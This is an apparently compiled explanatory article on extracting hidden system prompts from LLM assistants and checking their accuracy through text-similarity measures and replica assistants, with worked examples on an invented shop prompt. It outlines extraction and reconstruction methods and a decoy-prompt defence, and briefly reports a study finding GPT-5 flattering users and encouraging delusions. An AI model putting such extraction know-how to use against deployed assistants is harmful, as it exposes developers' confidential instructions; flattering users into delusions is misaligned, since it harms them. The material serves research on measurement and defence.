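# Measuring the accuracy of extracted system prompts by comparing behaviour with the original

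## Hidden instructions, how they are recovered, and what accuracy means

A system prompt is the text that a developer places before a conversation with a large language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text) to turn the general model into a particular assistant. It sets the assistant's role, rules, answer format and available tools. Users normally don't see it, but some have recovered the text, or something that looks like it, by getting the assistant to output it or by inferring it from the assistant's answers. Public collections now hold hundreds of these documents.

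Anyone who has the original prompt can compare a recovered text with it directly. Most people with a recovered text don't have the original, but they can test the text indirectly by building a second assistant from it, asking that assistant and the original one the same questions, and comparing their answers. The original assistant is the *target* and the second is the *replica* (papers also use mimic, shadow or clone). The value of a match between their answers depends on how the text was recovered and on which sense of "accurate" one has in mind.

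### What the instructions contain and why developers hide them

Suppose a hardware shop has a stock assistant on its website, with these instructions:

> You are the stock assistant of Harrow Lane Hardware. Answer questions about products, prices and availability, and nothing else. Before you state that an item is in stock, look it up with the stock tool. If fewer than five are left, offer to reserve one. Reply in at most three sentences and give prices in pounds. Never reveal what the shop pays its suppliers. If a customer mentions a smell of gas from a heater, tell them to leave the building and ring the gas emergency line.

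The shop is invented, but its prompt has typical contents. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of system prompts into role, format, tools, logic (in the shop's prompt, the line about fewer than five) and safety.

Real instructions are far longer and mostly concern tools and procedures. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) measured 407 leaked, reconstructed or officially published system prompts from 62 companies. Those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Across all 407, about 58% of the classifiable words concerned tools and procedures, 12% format and style, and only 5% safety. The classification was automatic and rough, matching reference labels on 35 of 48 sampled passages. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but the roughly tenfold gap between tools and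 safety would remain even with considerable error.

Much of the research on replicas concerns custom GPTs, assistants that people build on OpenAI's platform from written instructions and, optionally, files and connections to outside services. According to Wei and Xue's *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), the instructions usually include a role and a goal, rules for handling requests and formatting output, and a few worked examples.

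Developers hide their instructions mainly because the instructions are what they own. Any paying customer can use the underlying model, so whoever has the instructions can set up a rival at almost no cost. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers had kept the instructions confidential for 3,945 of 7,165 applications (55%) on Poe, a platform that gives them that option. Misuse is another concern. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions can contain the conditions under which an assistant makes exceptions to its safety rules, and that a person who knows those conditions can try to meet them.

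The secrecy is weak. In a collection of prompts that consists mostly of leaks, Patsakis and colleagues found at least one protective technique in the prompts of 35 of the 62 companies, most often just a line forbidding disclosure. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

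### Three routes to a recovered text

The most direct route is to have the target output its own instructions. The result is *extracted text*, whether the target reproduced the words or paraphrased them. This can work very well. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, planted prompts they already knew in 11 language models and tried to get them back. With GPT-4, 63% of their guesses contained every sentence of the original, and 86% covered at least nine tenths of it. (A single changed capital letter is enough to fail the stricter count, which explains part of the difference.)

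Faulty extractions tend to leave text out. Wei and Xue compared repeated extractions from the same custom GPTs and read the ones that disagreed. Some contained most of the instructions but lacked the lines that the builder had written to protect them. Such lines are therefore more likely than others to be missing. In the hardware shop's case, the sentence about supplier prices would probably be one of them. Wei and Xue also found extractions that mixed OpenAI's standard text with the builder's, and small errors such as "user" for "users".

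An extracted text may also describe the hidden instructions without quoting them. Zheng and colleagues collected texts from 41 commercial models and graded them. Only one, from xAI's Grok, contained the actual text with its markup. 29% were detailed accounts with specific rules and priorities, and 68% gave only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless. The researchers suggest that training has taught models to describe their behaviour rather than quote their instructions.

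A second route is to have the target describe, over several turns, what it does and how, and then have a person or another model write instructions that fit. The result is *reconstructed text*, a guess at the instructions based on the target's answers or its descriptions of itself. Wei and Xue used this method for custom GPTs that did not reveal their text directly. They reasoned that a model asked to write instructions for functions like its own will tend to produce something close to the instructions already in its context.

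Text recovered by this route paraphrases the original instructions and also elaborates on them. Li and colleagues tested a stock-keeping bot for a retail warehouse, whose instructions they knew word for word because they had generated them for the experiment. Their own method, which assembles a text in stages from many replies, recovered all three of the bot's functions and the rule that stock below ten units triggers a demand forecast. The recovered text also listed managing lead times, supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance, none of which the original mentions. It still scored 100% for recovered keywords, because that score counts how many of the original's key terms reappear and does not penalise additions.

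In principle, the third route needs no self-description from the assistant. A person collects ordinary answers and infers what instructions could have produced them. Sha and Zhang (2024), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models*, first trained classifiers to tell from an answer what type of prompt had produced it (a plain question, an assigned role or a set of worked examples), then had ChatGPT write a prompt of that type. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a separate language model to take a batch of answers and output a prompt. For assistants with system prompts, they used 64 short outputs drawn from four everyday requests. Some of those requests invited the assistant to describe itself, so this route overlaps with the second.

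These methods typically err by inventing content, since the inferring model has to fill every gap with something plausible. The model can also mistake requests in the questions for the hidden instructions. When Li and colleagues tried two of these methods on the warehouse bot, one returned an instruction to outline 16 key functions and compare the bot with ChatGPT, and the other returned an instruction to write four sections of numbered points. Both instructions evidently came from the requests used to draw out the answers. Longer prompts are harder to recover. On Li and colleagues' 150 test prompts, many of them long and structured, the method of Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov recovered on average fewer than 1% of the key terms.

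### Four things "accurate" can mean

A text can have many errors of one kind described above and none of another, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

One question is whether the text comes from the target's instructions or the model made it up. Language models are good at writing plausible system prompts. Of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues examined, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI, and a text with a false identity in its first line can otherwise look authentic. The researchers reached these models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Such a direct connection often carries only what the caller supplies, so some of the 41 may have had no hidden instructions to recover. The usual check is to repeat the attempt and see whether the results agree. The researchers concede that, when no outsider has seen the original,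 this measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy.

Recovering the exact wording matters in a dispute over copied text, or if a leaked line contains a password. It matters much less for cloning an application. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov call exact extraction "an overkill" for that purpose, since many differently worded prompts produce the same or similar outputs.

Completeness is a separate question, and the hardest to judge from the text itself, because nothing in the text shows that a line is missing. The fourth question is whether the text produces the same behaviour when someone installs it in an assistant. The first three questions concern *text fidelity*, which is how closely the recovered instructions match the originals in wording, meaning and structure. The fourth concerns *behavioural similarity*, which is how alike the answers or actions of the target and replica are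 when both get the same inputs.

Four possible recoveries of the hardware shop's instructions show how the answers come apart.

| Recovered text | Genuine? | Wording right? | Complete? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original without the line on supplier prices | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes | No | Yes, until someone asks what the shop pays |
| Every line, reworded | Yes | No | Yes | Very probably |
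| The original plus an invented duty to arrange deliveries | In part | In part | Yes | Yes, until someone asks about delivery |
| "Help customers of a hardware shop find products. Be brief." (guessed from answers) | No | No | No | Roughly, on everyday questions |

The last row is the difficult case for a behavioural test, because a guess that doesn't qualify as the original prompt could pass if every question were about paint and screws.

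### The formal picture

Li and colleagues write the relation between instructions and answers as a single equation. With *s* for the instructions (they use another letter), it is

y = f(LLM(x | s))

where *x* is the user's question, LLM(x | s) is everything the model produces for that question under those instructions, and *f* is whatever the interface does to the result before the user sees it. In a plain chatbot *f* changes nothing. In an agent, an assistant that operates tools or a screen, *f* can throw away nearly everything: the model's reasoning and its calls to tools vanish, and the user sees a final answer or a click. The hardware shop's customer reads that three drills are left and does not see the stock lookup behind the sentence. If a replica skipped the lookup and guessed three, *y* would be the same.

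Most deployed models choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same *x* and *s* give a different *y* from one run to the next. For each question, *s* fixes a distribution of answers, and a single answer is weak evidence about that distribution. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes between recovering one user's prompt from one observed output and recovering a system prompt from many outputs, y₁ to y_N, which an outsider can collect by continuing to ask questions. This section concerns the second problem, where the outsider has the advantage of choosing the questions.

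Running the equation forwards is easy, since anyone with *s* and the model can generate answers. A behavioural test runs it backwards, from *y* to *s*, and backwards it has no unique solution. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, build this into their definition of the task. Given a response *y*, they count as a solution any prompt in the set

{ x : the responses to x lie within a tolerance ε of y }

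whether or not it is the prompt that somebody actually used. (In their case *x* is the whole prompt.) Their technique trains a model to predict text from back to front, so that it starts from a response and generates what could have come before it, and from one response it can produce several different prompts that all lead to similar answers. Results from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give some idea of how roomy such a set can be in practice. Their recovered prompts for one chat model had an average similarity in meaning to the originals of 96.7 out of 100, and only 21% of them were identical.

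So when a replica built from a text *s′* answers like the target, we can directly conclude only that *s′* is one of the instructions that would produce such answers to those questions, within the tester's chosen tolerance. Concluding that *s′* resembles *s* requires a separate argument.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, put text and behaviour into one formula. In their definition the best reconstruction is the prompt P that maximises

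sim(P, P\*), subject to sim(M(P, x), M(P\*, x)) > τ for every x in a test set

where P\* is the original, M the model, sim a measure of similarity and τ a threshold. In words: among all the prompts that make the model behave sufficiently like the original does, take the one whose text is closest to the original. The formula is tidy, and it also shows exactly what an outsider lacks. Without P\* nobody can compute the first term. The second term is still within reach, because the target supplies M(P\*, x) to anyone who asks it a question, and so a condition that was meant to accompany the comparison of texts ends up as the whole of the evidence.

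### Laboratory and field

In a laboratory study, the researchers have P\* because they write or borrow the instructions and install them in an assistant themselves. They then try to recover the instructions and compare the result with the original, so they can measure text and behaviour separately. Sha and Zhang reported prompt similarity and answer similarity. Li and colleagues also report both, calling them fidelity and functionality, for prompts that range from about 100 tokens (word fragments) to more than 4,000. Only studies of this kind can show whether accuracy in text and accuracy in behaviour rise and fall together.

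In a field case, the target belongs to someone else. After their controlled experiments, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito also recovered texts from commercial products and noted that for most of these it is generally impossible to verify the result. Wei and Xue, who worked with 10,000 custom GPTs, addressed this problem by building replicas of some of them. They assumed that the more consistently a replica functions like its target, the more closely the recovered instructions resemble the real ones.

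For some deployed systems, the original prompt is available for comparison. xAI has published Grok's system prompt, and the text that Zheng and colleagues had recovered scored 0.89 against it on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. They also compared the prompts recovered from two coding assistants with the assistants' public source code, and the scores were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. With scores this varied, a method's success rate on one target may not hold for another.

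A published original may itself be partial. Patsakis and colleagues compared five system prompts that Anthropic had published for its Claude models with leaked versions. The official texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Four of the leaks contained between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the official text, and the fifth contained only 38%. This is decent evidence that those four leaks contain genuine material. But about 17,000 words per document, mostly about tools, have no official text to be checked against, and the researchers warn that leaked files in general may be partial, reconstructed or modified.

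### Who needs to know

The kind of accuracy that matters depends on who is measuring it. A developer whose instructions have leaked has the easiest task, because they can compare the extracted text with the original. They can also test a replica built from the extracted text to see how good a copy a competitor could make. A text that produces the same behaviour as the original is a commercial loss even if every sentence differs. Credentials are the exception, because one correct line is enough to do the damage. OWASP advises leaving credentials out of system prompts.

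Researchers who audit deployed assistants don't have the original prompt. They care most that the recovered text is genuine and complete, because they would falsely accuse a company if they quoted an invented line and might wrongly clear it if they missed a real one. Some audits don't use recovered text. *Don't Change My View* (2025), on auditing models for ideological bias, draws on Prompt Detective, a statistical test by Levin and colleagues. The test compares answers produced under two system prompts and estimates whether they differ by more than chance. Such a test can show that two prompts differ, but not what either contains.

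Owners who suspect copying are in the opposite position, because they have the original prompt but cannot see the suspect's. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, designed a method for this case that compares answers. They call two prompts functionally equivalent if they elicit comparable task behaviour, a definition that covers a copy even if the thief has reworded every line. They present the method as a way to confirm or refute a suspicion about one deployment, not to search a marketplace for copies.

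## Checking the extracted text before testing behaviour

Building a replica and questioning two assistants takes much longer than reading a document, so a tester should first discard extracted texts that are plainly bad. Every check compares the extracted text either with the original, if the developer has published it or the tester wrote it for an experiment, or, more often, with a second extraction from the same target. Researchers use the same few measures in both cases, several of them borrowed from machine translation and summarisation.

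### Measuring likeness, worked on one sentence

One rule in the hardware shop's prompt reads: "If fewer than five are left, offer to reserve one." Suppose three attempts to recover this rule produce three different versions.

- Reversed: "If fewer than five are left, refuse to reserve one."
- Reworded: "When stock drops below five, suggest a reservation."
- Padded: "If fewer than five are left, offer to reserve one. Arrange delivery and suggest a similar product."

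The shop's owner would accept only the reworded version.

*Jaccard overlap* is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either. The original and the reversed version have ten distinct words each and share nine, which gives 9/11, or 0.82. The reworded version shares only the word "five" with the original, which gives 1/17, or 0.06.

Jaccard overlap ignores word order. The *longest common subsequence* takes order into account. It is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the reversed version, it has nine words, everything but the verb. Recall, the share of the original that was recovered, is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the original. Precision, the share of the recovered text that matches the original, is the same length divided by the length of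 the recovered text. *ROUGE-L* usually combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), with P for precision and R for recall. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito use recall alone. Their looser criterion for a successful extraction is a recall of at least 90%, which the reversed rule would just meet if length is counted in words.

A *substring match* is stricter, since the recovered text must contain the original sentence exactly. Zhang and colleagues search for each sentence separately because models often open with a polite phrase or number the lines, which would make a search for the whole prompt fail.

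*BLEU* works with sequences. It takes the shares of the recovered text's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the original, multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. (A penalty applies if the recovered text is shorter than the original.) For the reversed version the sum is

(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) = 0.1875^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

The reworded version has no pair of words in common with the original, so it gets zero.

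| Measure | Reversed | Reworded | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Common subsequence, recall | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Common subsequence, precision | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Contains the exact sentence | No | No | Yes |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 | 0.55 |

The only acceptable version ranks last in every row that has numbers. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a study of the security of the models inside AI agents, uses the lower of precision and recall, which penalises padding. This lowers the padded version's score from 1.00 to 0.59 but leaves the reversed version's at 0.90.

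Two other measures try to capture meaning, and both need a trained model, so nobody can work them out by hand. *BERTScore* gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words around it, pairs each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text, and averages the similarities. *Embedding similarity* gives each whole text a single vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

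sim(A, B) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Texts on similar topics get vectors that point in similar directions, and two identical texts have a cosine similarity of 1. Different embedding models give different scores for the same pair of texts, so a 0.8 in one study may not indicate the same degree of similarity as a 0.8 in another.

### High scores for wrong texts

Li and colleagues give a more extreme example than the hardware shop's. Their target sentence is an instruction for an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One candidate copies the sentence but has the agent refuse each action. The other wraps the task in markup tags and rewords it as a request for future appointments and a short overview. The candidate with the refusals scores 59.11 out of 100 on BLEU and 96.72 out of 100 on BERTScore, while the one that keeps the task scores 2.54 and 86.53.

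Li and colleagues wrote the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often real extractions reverse a rule. But system prompts are unusually vulnerable to this error, because many of their rules depend on "never", "only" or "unless", and losing one such word barely changes a score that averages over hundreds of others.

Worthless text can also get a high BERTScore. Li and colleagues' simplest method scored 78 on an agent that operates a phone, yet their example of the extracted text is a single line about answering from the chat history. The usable part of the scale therefore runs from somewhere in the seventies to 100. *RepeatLeakage* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides this range into bands: 99 to 100 is a near-perfect copy, 98 to 99 means a sentence or two is missing, 90 to 98 means a paragraph or two is missing, and anything lower is a failure. Li and colleagues' reversed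 sentence would fall in the third band, so a tester using only the bands would look for a missing paragraph instead of a reversed meaning.

Li and colleagues prefer embedding similarity to the word-based measures, but their own results show that it fails in another way. One attempt on their stock-keeping bot returned only an empty report form, with "N/A" in the fields and a remark that the product code was missing. It scored 82.91, while the far more complete text that their own method recovered scored 85.24. The real prompt does prescribe that report form, and both texts are about warehouse stock, which seems to be most of what the score reflects. On another phone agent, a recovered text with none of the original's key terms still scored 74.38.

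To separate such cases, they introduced *structural keyword matching*. A language model reads the original prompt and lists its structural terms: the assistant's name and role, the vocabulary of its field, and the names of its functions and their parameters. The model must leave out adverbs such as "carefully" and generic verbs, and merge near-synonyms. The score is the percentage of the listed terms that appear in the recovered text. The empty form scores 42.85 and the fuller text 100, so the measure separates them in this case. Across their 150 test prompts, their own method averaged 75 on embedding similarity but only 31 on keywords, which suggests that a recovered text can cover the right topics and still lack much of the original's structure.

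The score of 100 doesn't reflect the duties that the fuller text adds. Keyword matching wouldn't reliably catch a reversal either, because the refusing sentence still mentions the calendar, the meetings and the summary. The model also seems to have drawn up a new keyword list for at least some of the comparisons. For the same stock bot, Li and colleagues report keyword scores of 7.14% and 16.28% for two other recovered texts. The first fits one term out of 14 and the second fits seven out of 43, and no list of a sensible length yields both. If the list did change, small differences in this score mean nothing.

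These measures are useful for sorting a large number of texts and for finding where two long documents differ, but they don't replace reading the two texts side by side, rule by rule. They also don't show whether a text with a good score makes a good replica, which Li and colleagues tested by comparing answers.

### Comparing one extraction with another

A tester who doesn't have the original can extract the text several times by different means and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that if separate attempts on the same prompt produce consistent texts, the model is less likely to have made them up.

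They also measured how well this works. They collected 16,000 extractions of prompts they knew and trained a small language model to look at one extraction alongside others from the same target and estimate how much of the hidden prompt it contained. When the estimate was above 90%, the extraction really was a success more than nine times in ten, for every model in their comparison except the weakest, Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80%. Those are good odds, but the conditions were kind. There was always a hidden prompt to find, it was usually short, and nothing in it forbade disclosure. (Wei and Xue later used repeated extraction on 500 custom GPTs, where builders often do forbid it.)

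Zheng and colleagues replaced the trained estimator with plain embedding similarity. They compute two figures for each target. One is the similarity between two texts that the same method extracted, and the other is the similarity between texts from different methods. The consistency score is their average:

consistency = (s_same + s_different) / 2

A target counts as successfully extracted if the score reaches 0.7. All 41 commercial models in the study passed. With a threshold of 0.75, 90% would have passed; with 0.80, 73%; with 0.85, 46%. The researchers chose 0.7 after examining the score distributions of successful and failed attempts, and they intended it to reject invented and generic answers. Because all 41 targets passed, these results give little evidence that it does.

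Zheng and colleagues support the consistency score, which measures how well the extracted texts agree with each other, mainly with a correlation. In runs where they knew the planted prompt, consistency rose and fell with true similarity to that prompt, with a correlation coefficient of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). But they computed it over conversations in progress. Both numbers tend to climb as a conversation goes on and the model discloses more, so a strong correlation would appear even if consistency were a poor guide to similarity at the end. A strong correlation also doesn't mean that the two numbers are close. When the researchers planted a known prompt in Claude Opus 4.5, with no instruction to protect it, the recovered text had a similarity of 0.60 to the original, while the same model's consistency score in the main study was 0.87. For Gemini 3 Pro the two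 figures were 0.70 and 0.85. These come from separate runs with different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but in both cases the extracted texts agreed with each other better than a recovered text agreed with the original.

The planted prompts are a bigger worry. In the controlled tests of defences, Zheng and colleagues built each prompt from the identity and guidelines they had earlier extracted from the same model. A typical prompt names the model and its developer, asks it to be helpful, safe and honest, and lists things to refuse. A model that ignored this text and described itself as it always does would still give descriptions that agree with each other and resemble the planted prompt, since the prompt came from such descriptions. If the correlation comes from prompts like these, it can't show whether a model was reproducing the planted prompt or giving its usual self-description.

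### How consistent texts can be wrong

A language model often invents similar text each time, because the same training produces the same habits, but the check assumes that inventions vary. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their score with two texts that different methods drew from one model. In both, the model introduces itself as an AI assistant from a certain company, says it is helpful, safe and honest, and declines harmful or illegal requests. The similarity is 0.891, and they count the case as a success with high confidence. Nearly any chat model would produce both texts without hidden instructions. The example is not unusual, since 68% of the texts in the study were of this generic kind.

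StepFun's model Step3 passed with a score of 0.770 even though it named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on the extraction method. Any real prompt would have identified the developer in its first line, but the paragraphs after the name were similar enough for the model to pass. Its similarity between different methods was 0.689, below the threshold, but averaging this with a good score for repeating a single method raised the result above it. Four other models passed in the same way. The similarity between methods is more informative, since asking one question twice mostly tests whether the model gives stable answers. Testers would do better to report the two figures separately.

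(The study's records are not quite in order either. The caption to the full results says that the researchers recorded same-method figures for only two models and cross-method figures for 32, but the table has both for all 41.)

Developers can also make repeated extractions agree on a false prompt. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) includes a defence that plants a fake prompt alongside the real one. In one example, the real task is to classify sentences as positive or negative, and the fake prompt describes a superhero. Ten extractions using ten different methods could all return accurate copies of the fake prompt. Only testing the assistant's behaviour would reveal the mistake, because the assistant would still classify sentences.

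Agreement between extractions is better judged line by line than by one number for the whole document. If every extraction from the hardware shop's assistant contains the threshold of five, that is decent evidence that the threshold is real, since nothing about hardware shops suggests five in particular. A line about being polite to customers may also be real, but finding it in every extraction is almost no evidence that it is. Most of the evidence comes from numbers, odd names, tool parameters and rules that a sensible person wouldn't guess.

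### Whether there was anything to extract

A generic text might be a poor paraphrase of a real prompt. It might also be the only answer available, because the direct connection that Zheng and colleagues used, a programming interface (API), carried no prompt. A company's chat app and its API can set up the same model differently. Anthropic's *System prompts* page for developers explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and that updates to that prompt do not apply to the API.

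In the study, Claude Opus 4.5's first reply on the subject described its identity and principles but denied having a verbatim document. The researchers logged this as a partial result and continued with longer conversations until they had a result they rated a success. If the connection carried no system prompt, the denial was correct, and that result was an account of how Anthropic had trained the model.

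An API can add hidden text to the context, though. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) reports sending GPT-5 a two-word request for the current date through the API and getting the right answer. Training can't supply today's date, so it must have come from the context. The answer was still right when he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French. Another user had extracted a few lines of text containing the date, a note that the model was running behind an API, and a setting of 3 for how wordy its answers should be. Willison couldn't confirm that text, but when he asked the model about the setting, using the text's peculiar word for it, the answer was about 3 out of 10. This modestly supports the extracted text, because his question included the word but not the number.

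If that extraction is right, GPT-5's hidden text is short and technical, with no principles or list of forbidden subjects, whereas a typical text in Zheng and colleagues' collection is several hundred words on helpfulness and safety. Of their 41 targets, 23 were open models, whose weights anyone can download, and six were versions the community had trained further. People who host such models have no particular reason to add a company prompt.

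The content of the collection fits this reading. Of 46 texts (the 41, plus five from parts of a coding assistant), 96% mention avoiding harm, 91% helpfulness and 89% honesty. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the industry has converged on the same principles in its prompts. The overlap could just as well show that the models had similar training and described it in similar terms. The 11 models that named the wrong developer favour the second explanation. No company would write a competitor's name into its own instructions, so at least that part of those 11 texts came from somewhere else, and Zheng and colleagues attribute it to training data. Six of the 11 did not give the right name under any method.

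Before doing anything else, a tester can find out whether a particular target has a system prompt by asking, as Willison did, for information that could only come from a hidden text. This check is hardly needed for a custom GPT or a shop's assistant, which somebody has evidently configured.

### Published and packaged originals

A few extractions can be compared with a text from the developer. Zheng and colleagues offer two such comparisons as evidence for their method. Their extracted Grok prompt scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI published. They also tested a prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding assistant, which hands some of its work to helper agents that have their own prompts. Their extracted prompt for the helper that explores files scored 0.94 against a version that others had unpacked from the installed software. Both versions allow the helper to read files but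 not to create, change or delete them.

The details in the Claude Code text are specific enough to make it convincing, but it is limited evidence about the other targets. Claude Code's main agent output its own prompt in response to a simple request, and Grok disclosed its prompt most readily of the 41 models, so both comparisons involve prompts that were easy to extract. Nobody has an original for the generic two thirds, and Zheng and colleagues' lower scores on other systems, such as 0.67 for Codex CLI, suggest that the average extraction scores some way below 0.9.

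Grok's similarity score of 0.89 has two possible explanations. The researchers used the API, whereas xAI describes its published prompts as those of the Grok chat assistant and the Grok bot on the social network X. Yet the text they extracted mentions SuperGrok, a consumer subscription. Either xAI uses some of the same text in the API and its consumer products, or the model reproduced the published prompt from its training data. Both would make the extraction similar to the published prompt. A safer comparison uses a text that became public only after the model's training ended.

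Published prompts can also be incomplete. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions, which it doesn't publish. An accurate and complete extraction from a chat with search turned on would therefore differ from the published text. Willison found a worse gap at xAI in July 2025. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI published an explanation that quoted a line from the system prompt about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. That line appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company was updating by hand. An auditor who had extracted the line and checked it against the published prompts would have concluded that the model made it up.

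Differences between the extracted text and the original can also arise because the prompt changed before the extraction. Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt through several languages, translated the results back into English, and compared them with a version that an Anthropic employee had posted about a week earlier. Three sentences were missing every time, all on contentious matters such as stereotypes and controversial views, and there was a new sentence about not being able to open links. They thought it plausible that the prompt had changed in between. The new sentence supports this explanation, because a model's tendency to skip contentious passages wouldn't account for an added sentence about links. But a model might still skip the three missing sentences every time, and agreement across languages can't rule that out. Checking for changes is easier with later models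 because Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, turned Anthropic's published prompts into a dated history, from which a tester can pick the version in force on the day of the extraction.

For software that runs on the user's own computer, the best reference is what the program sends. Zechner (2025) added a few lines of code to Claude Code that wrote every request and response to a file. The requests contain the complete system prompt and tool descriptions, which the program's ordinary conversation logs leave out. Logging requests is better than unpacking the software, because a package may hold fragments that the program combines differently from one session to the next. A package can still help with older versions. *Inside Claude Code*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic accidentally shipped version 2.1.88 in March 2026 with a file that exposed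 more than 512,000 lines of the program's source code. Neither method is available for an assistant that runs on somebody else's server.

Where the only official text is partial, it makes sense to measure just recall, the share of the official text that the extraction contains. A long extraction shouldn't be marked down for including material that the company never published. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memories of assistants, used leaked prompts carefully where it could. To imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers started from a leaked prompt of its sibling Opus 4.6, then checked it against a separate extraction from Sonnet and against Anthropic's release notes. For the Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek, they had nothing to check and used a generic prompt that they had adapted from GPT's.

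### Copying and composing

The doubts about generic texts and about Grok both arise because a model that outputs its "instructions" may be copying words from its context or composing them from what it learned in training. Peng and colleagues looked for this difference inside the model, and argue that the text deserves high confidence if the model was repeating it.

They gave three small open models two tasks: completing a sentence that states a fact, such as the capital of France, and repeating the sentence. They then added random noise to the vector of one noun in the sentence (such as "France") and measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct first word of its answer. In Llama-3, this probability fell from 0.92 to 0.40 for completing the fact, but only from 0.75 to 0.69 for repeating. In Phi-3, it fell from 0.94 to 0.66 for completing the fact and stayed above 0.99 for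 repeating. When they restored the clean values in one layer at a time, factual recall partly recovered (to 0.63 in Llama-3) and repeating changed little. They conclude that repeating draws on the context and not on stored knowledge.

The exception was questions, which Qwen2 repeated better with noise, as its score rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Peng and colleagues explain that the model had competing tendencies to repeat the question and to answer it, and that corrupting the noun weakened the tendency to answer.

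The conclusion is probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the scores make it appear. It scored only the first word of the repetition, which was deliberately left free of noise. A model can repeat "The" correctly even if it can't recover which country comes later. Copying a thousand-word prompt also gives the model more chances to start composing its own text instead.

Text that a model has repeated comes from its context, but an outsider still needs to know whether the model was repeating. Outsiders can't run the experiment on a commercial model to find out, because it requires altering the model's internal values. Peng and colleagues also planted 90 leaked prompts in their three models. Between 69% and 78% of single attempts returned a near-perfect copy, and 7% to 9% failed outright. The same request produced both the successes and the failures, so the request alone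 doesn't show whether the extracted text is accurate.

An outsider can compare the wording of several extractions. Copies of the same passage should match word for word, whereas descriptions of the same habits will agree in meaning but differ in phrasing. A tester can therefore compute the longest common subsequence and the embedding similarity for each pair. If both are high, the model was most likely copying, although a decoy or a memorised public prompt would produce the same result. If only the embedding similarity is high, as with the two self-descriptions that scored 0.891, the text is best treated as reconstructed, even though the target model produced it under the heading "my instructions".

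## Building a replica that differs from the original only in its instructions

In the equation y = f(LLM(x | s)), a fair replica has the same model as the target and the same *f*, the interface's processing of the answer, so that only the instructions *s* can differ. If anything else differs, it could explain a difference between the two assistants' answers even when the extracted text is accurate. Similar answers support the extracted text only if nothing else explains the similarity.

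Any difference between the replica and the original other than their instructions usually lowers the similarity score, which makes a correct extracted prompt look wrong. But the features they share raise the score for every candidate prompt, including a bad one. For example, the hardware shop's assistant and a replica with blank instructions would give much the same advice on how to hang a shelf, because they run on the same model. The tester should therefore match as much as possible, then put a control prompt (instructions known not to be the original) through exactly the same set-up.

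### The model, the date and the settings

A tester can sometimes see which model the target uses, but often has to guess on a company's own website. In a custom GPT, the model can vary between users. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the builder only recommends a model, users can switch to another, and ChatGPT may substitute a similar one if the recommended model is unavailable. Using the wrong model in the replica nearly always lowers the score, and using one from a different family may make the effect of the instructions harder to see.

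A model's name doesn't fix its behaviour either, because companies update models without announcing it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded ChatGPT's replies over 20 turns. They compared their October 2025 results with results from August that used the same 14 opening prompts and the same API name. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, as helpful behaviour. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o had hardly changed. A perfectly extracted prompt could therefore fail the test if the replica's answers are compared with answers saved from the target two months earlier. Sending each question to both assistants at nearly the same time avoids this problem.

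Sampling settings control how random the answers are. The best known is *temperature*, and at zero the model nearly always gives its likeliest answer. Chat products rarely show these settings, and a wrong guess can push the score up as well as down. Suppose the hardware shop's assistant offers a reservation in 70% of its answers to some question and doesn't in the other 30%. Two of its own answers agree with probability

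0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A replica at temperature zero that always offers the reservation agrees with the target 70% of the time, which is more often than two of the target's own responses agree with each other. A replica with a different system prompt would agree just as often if its most likely answer were the same.

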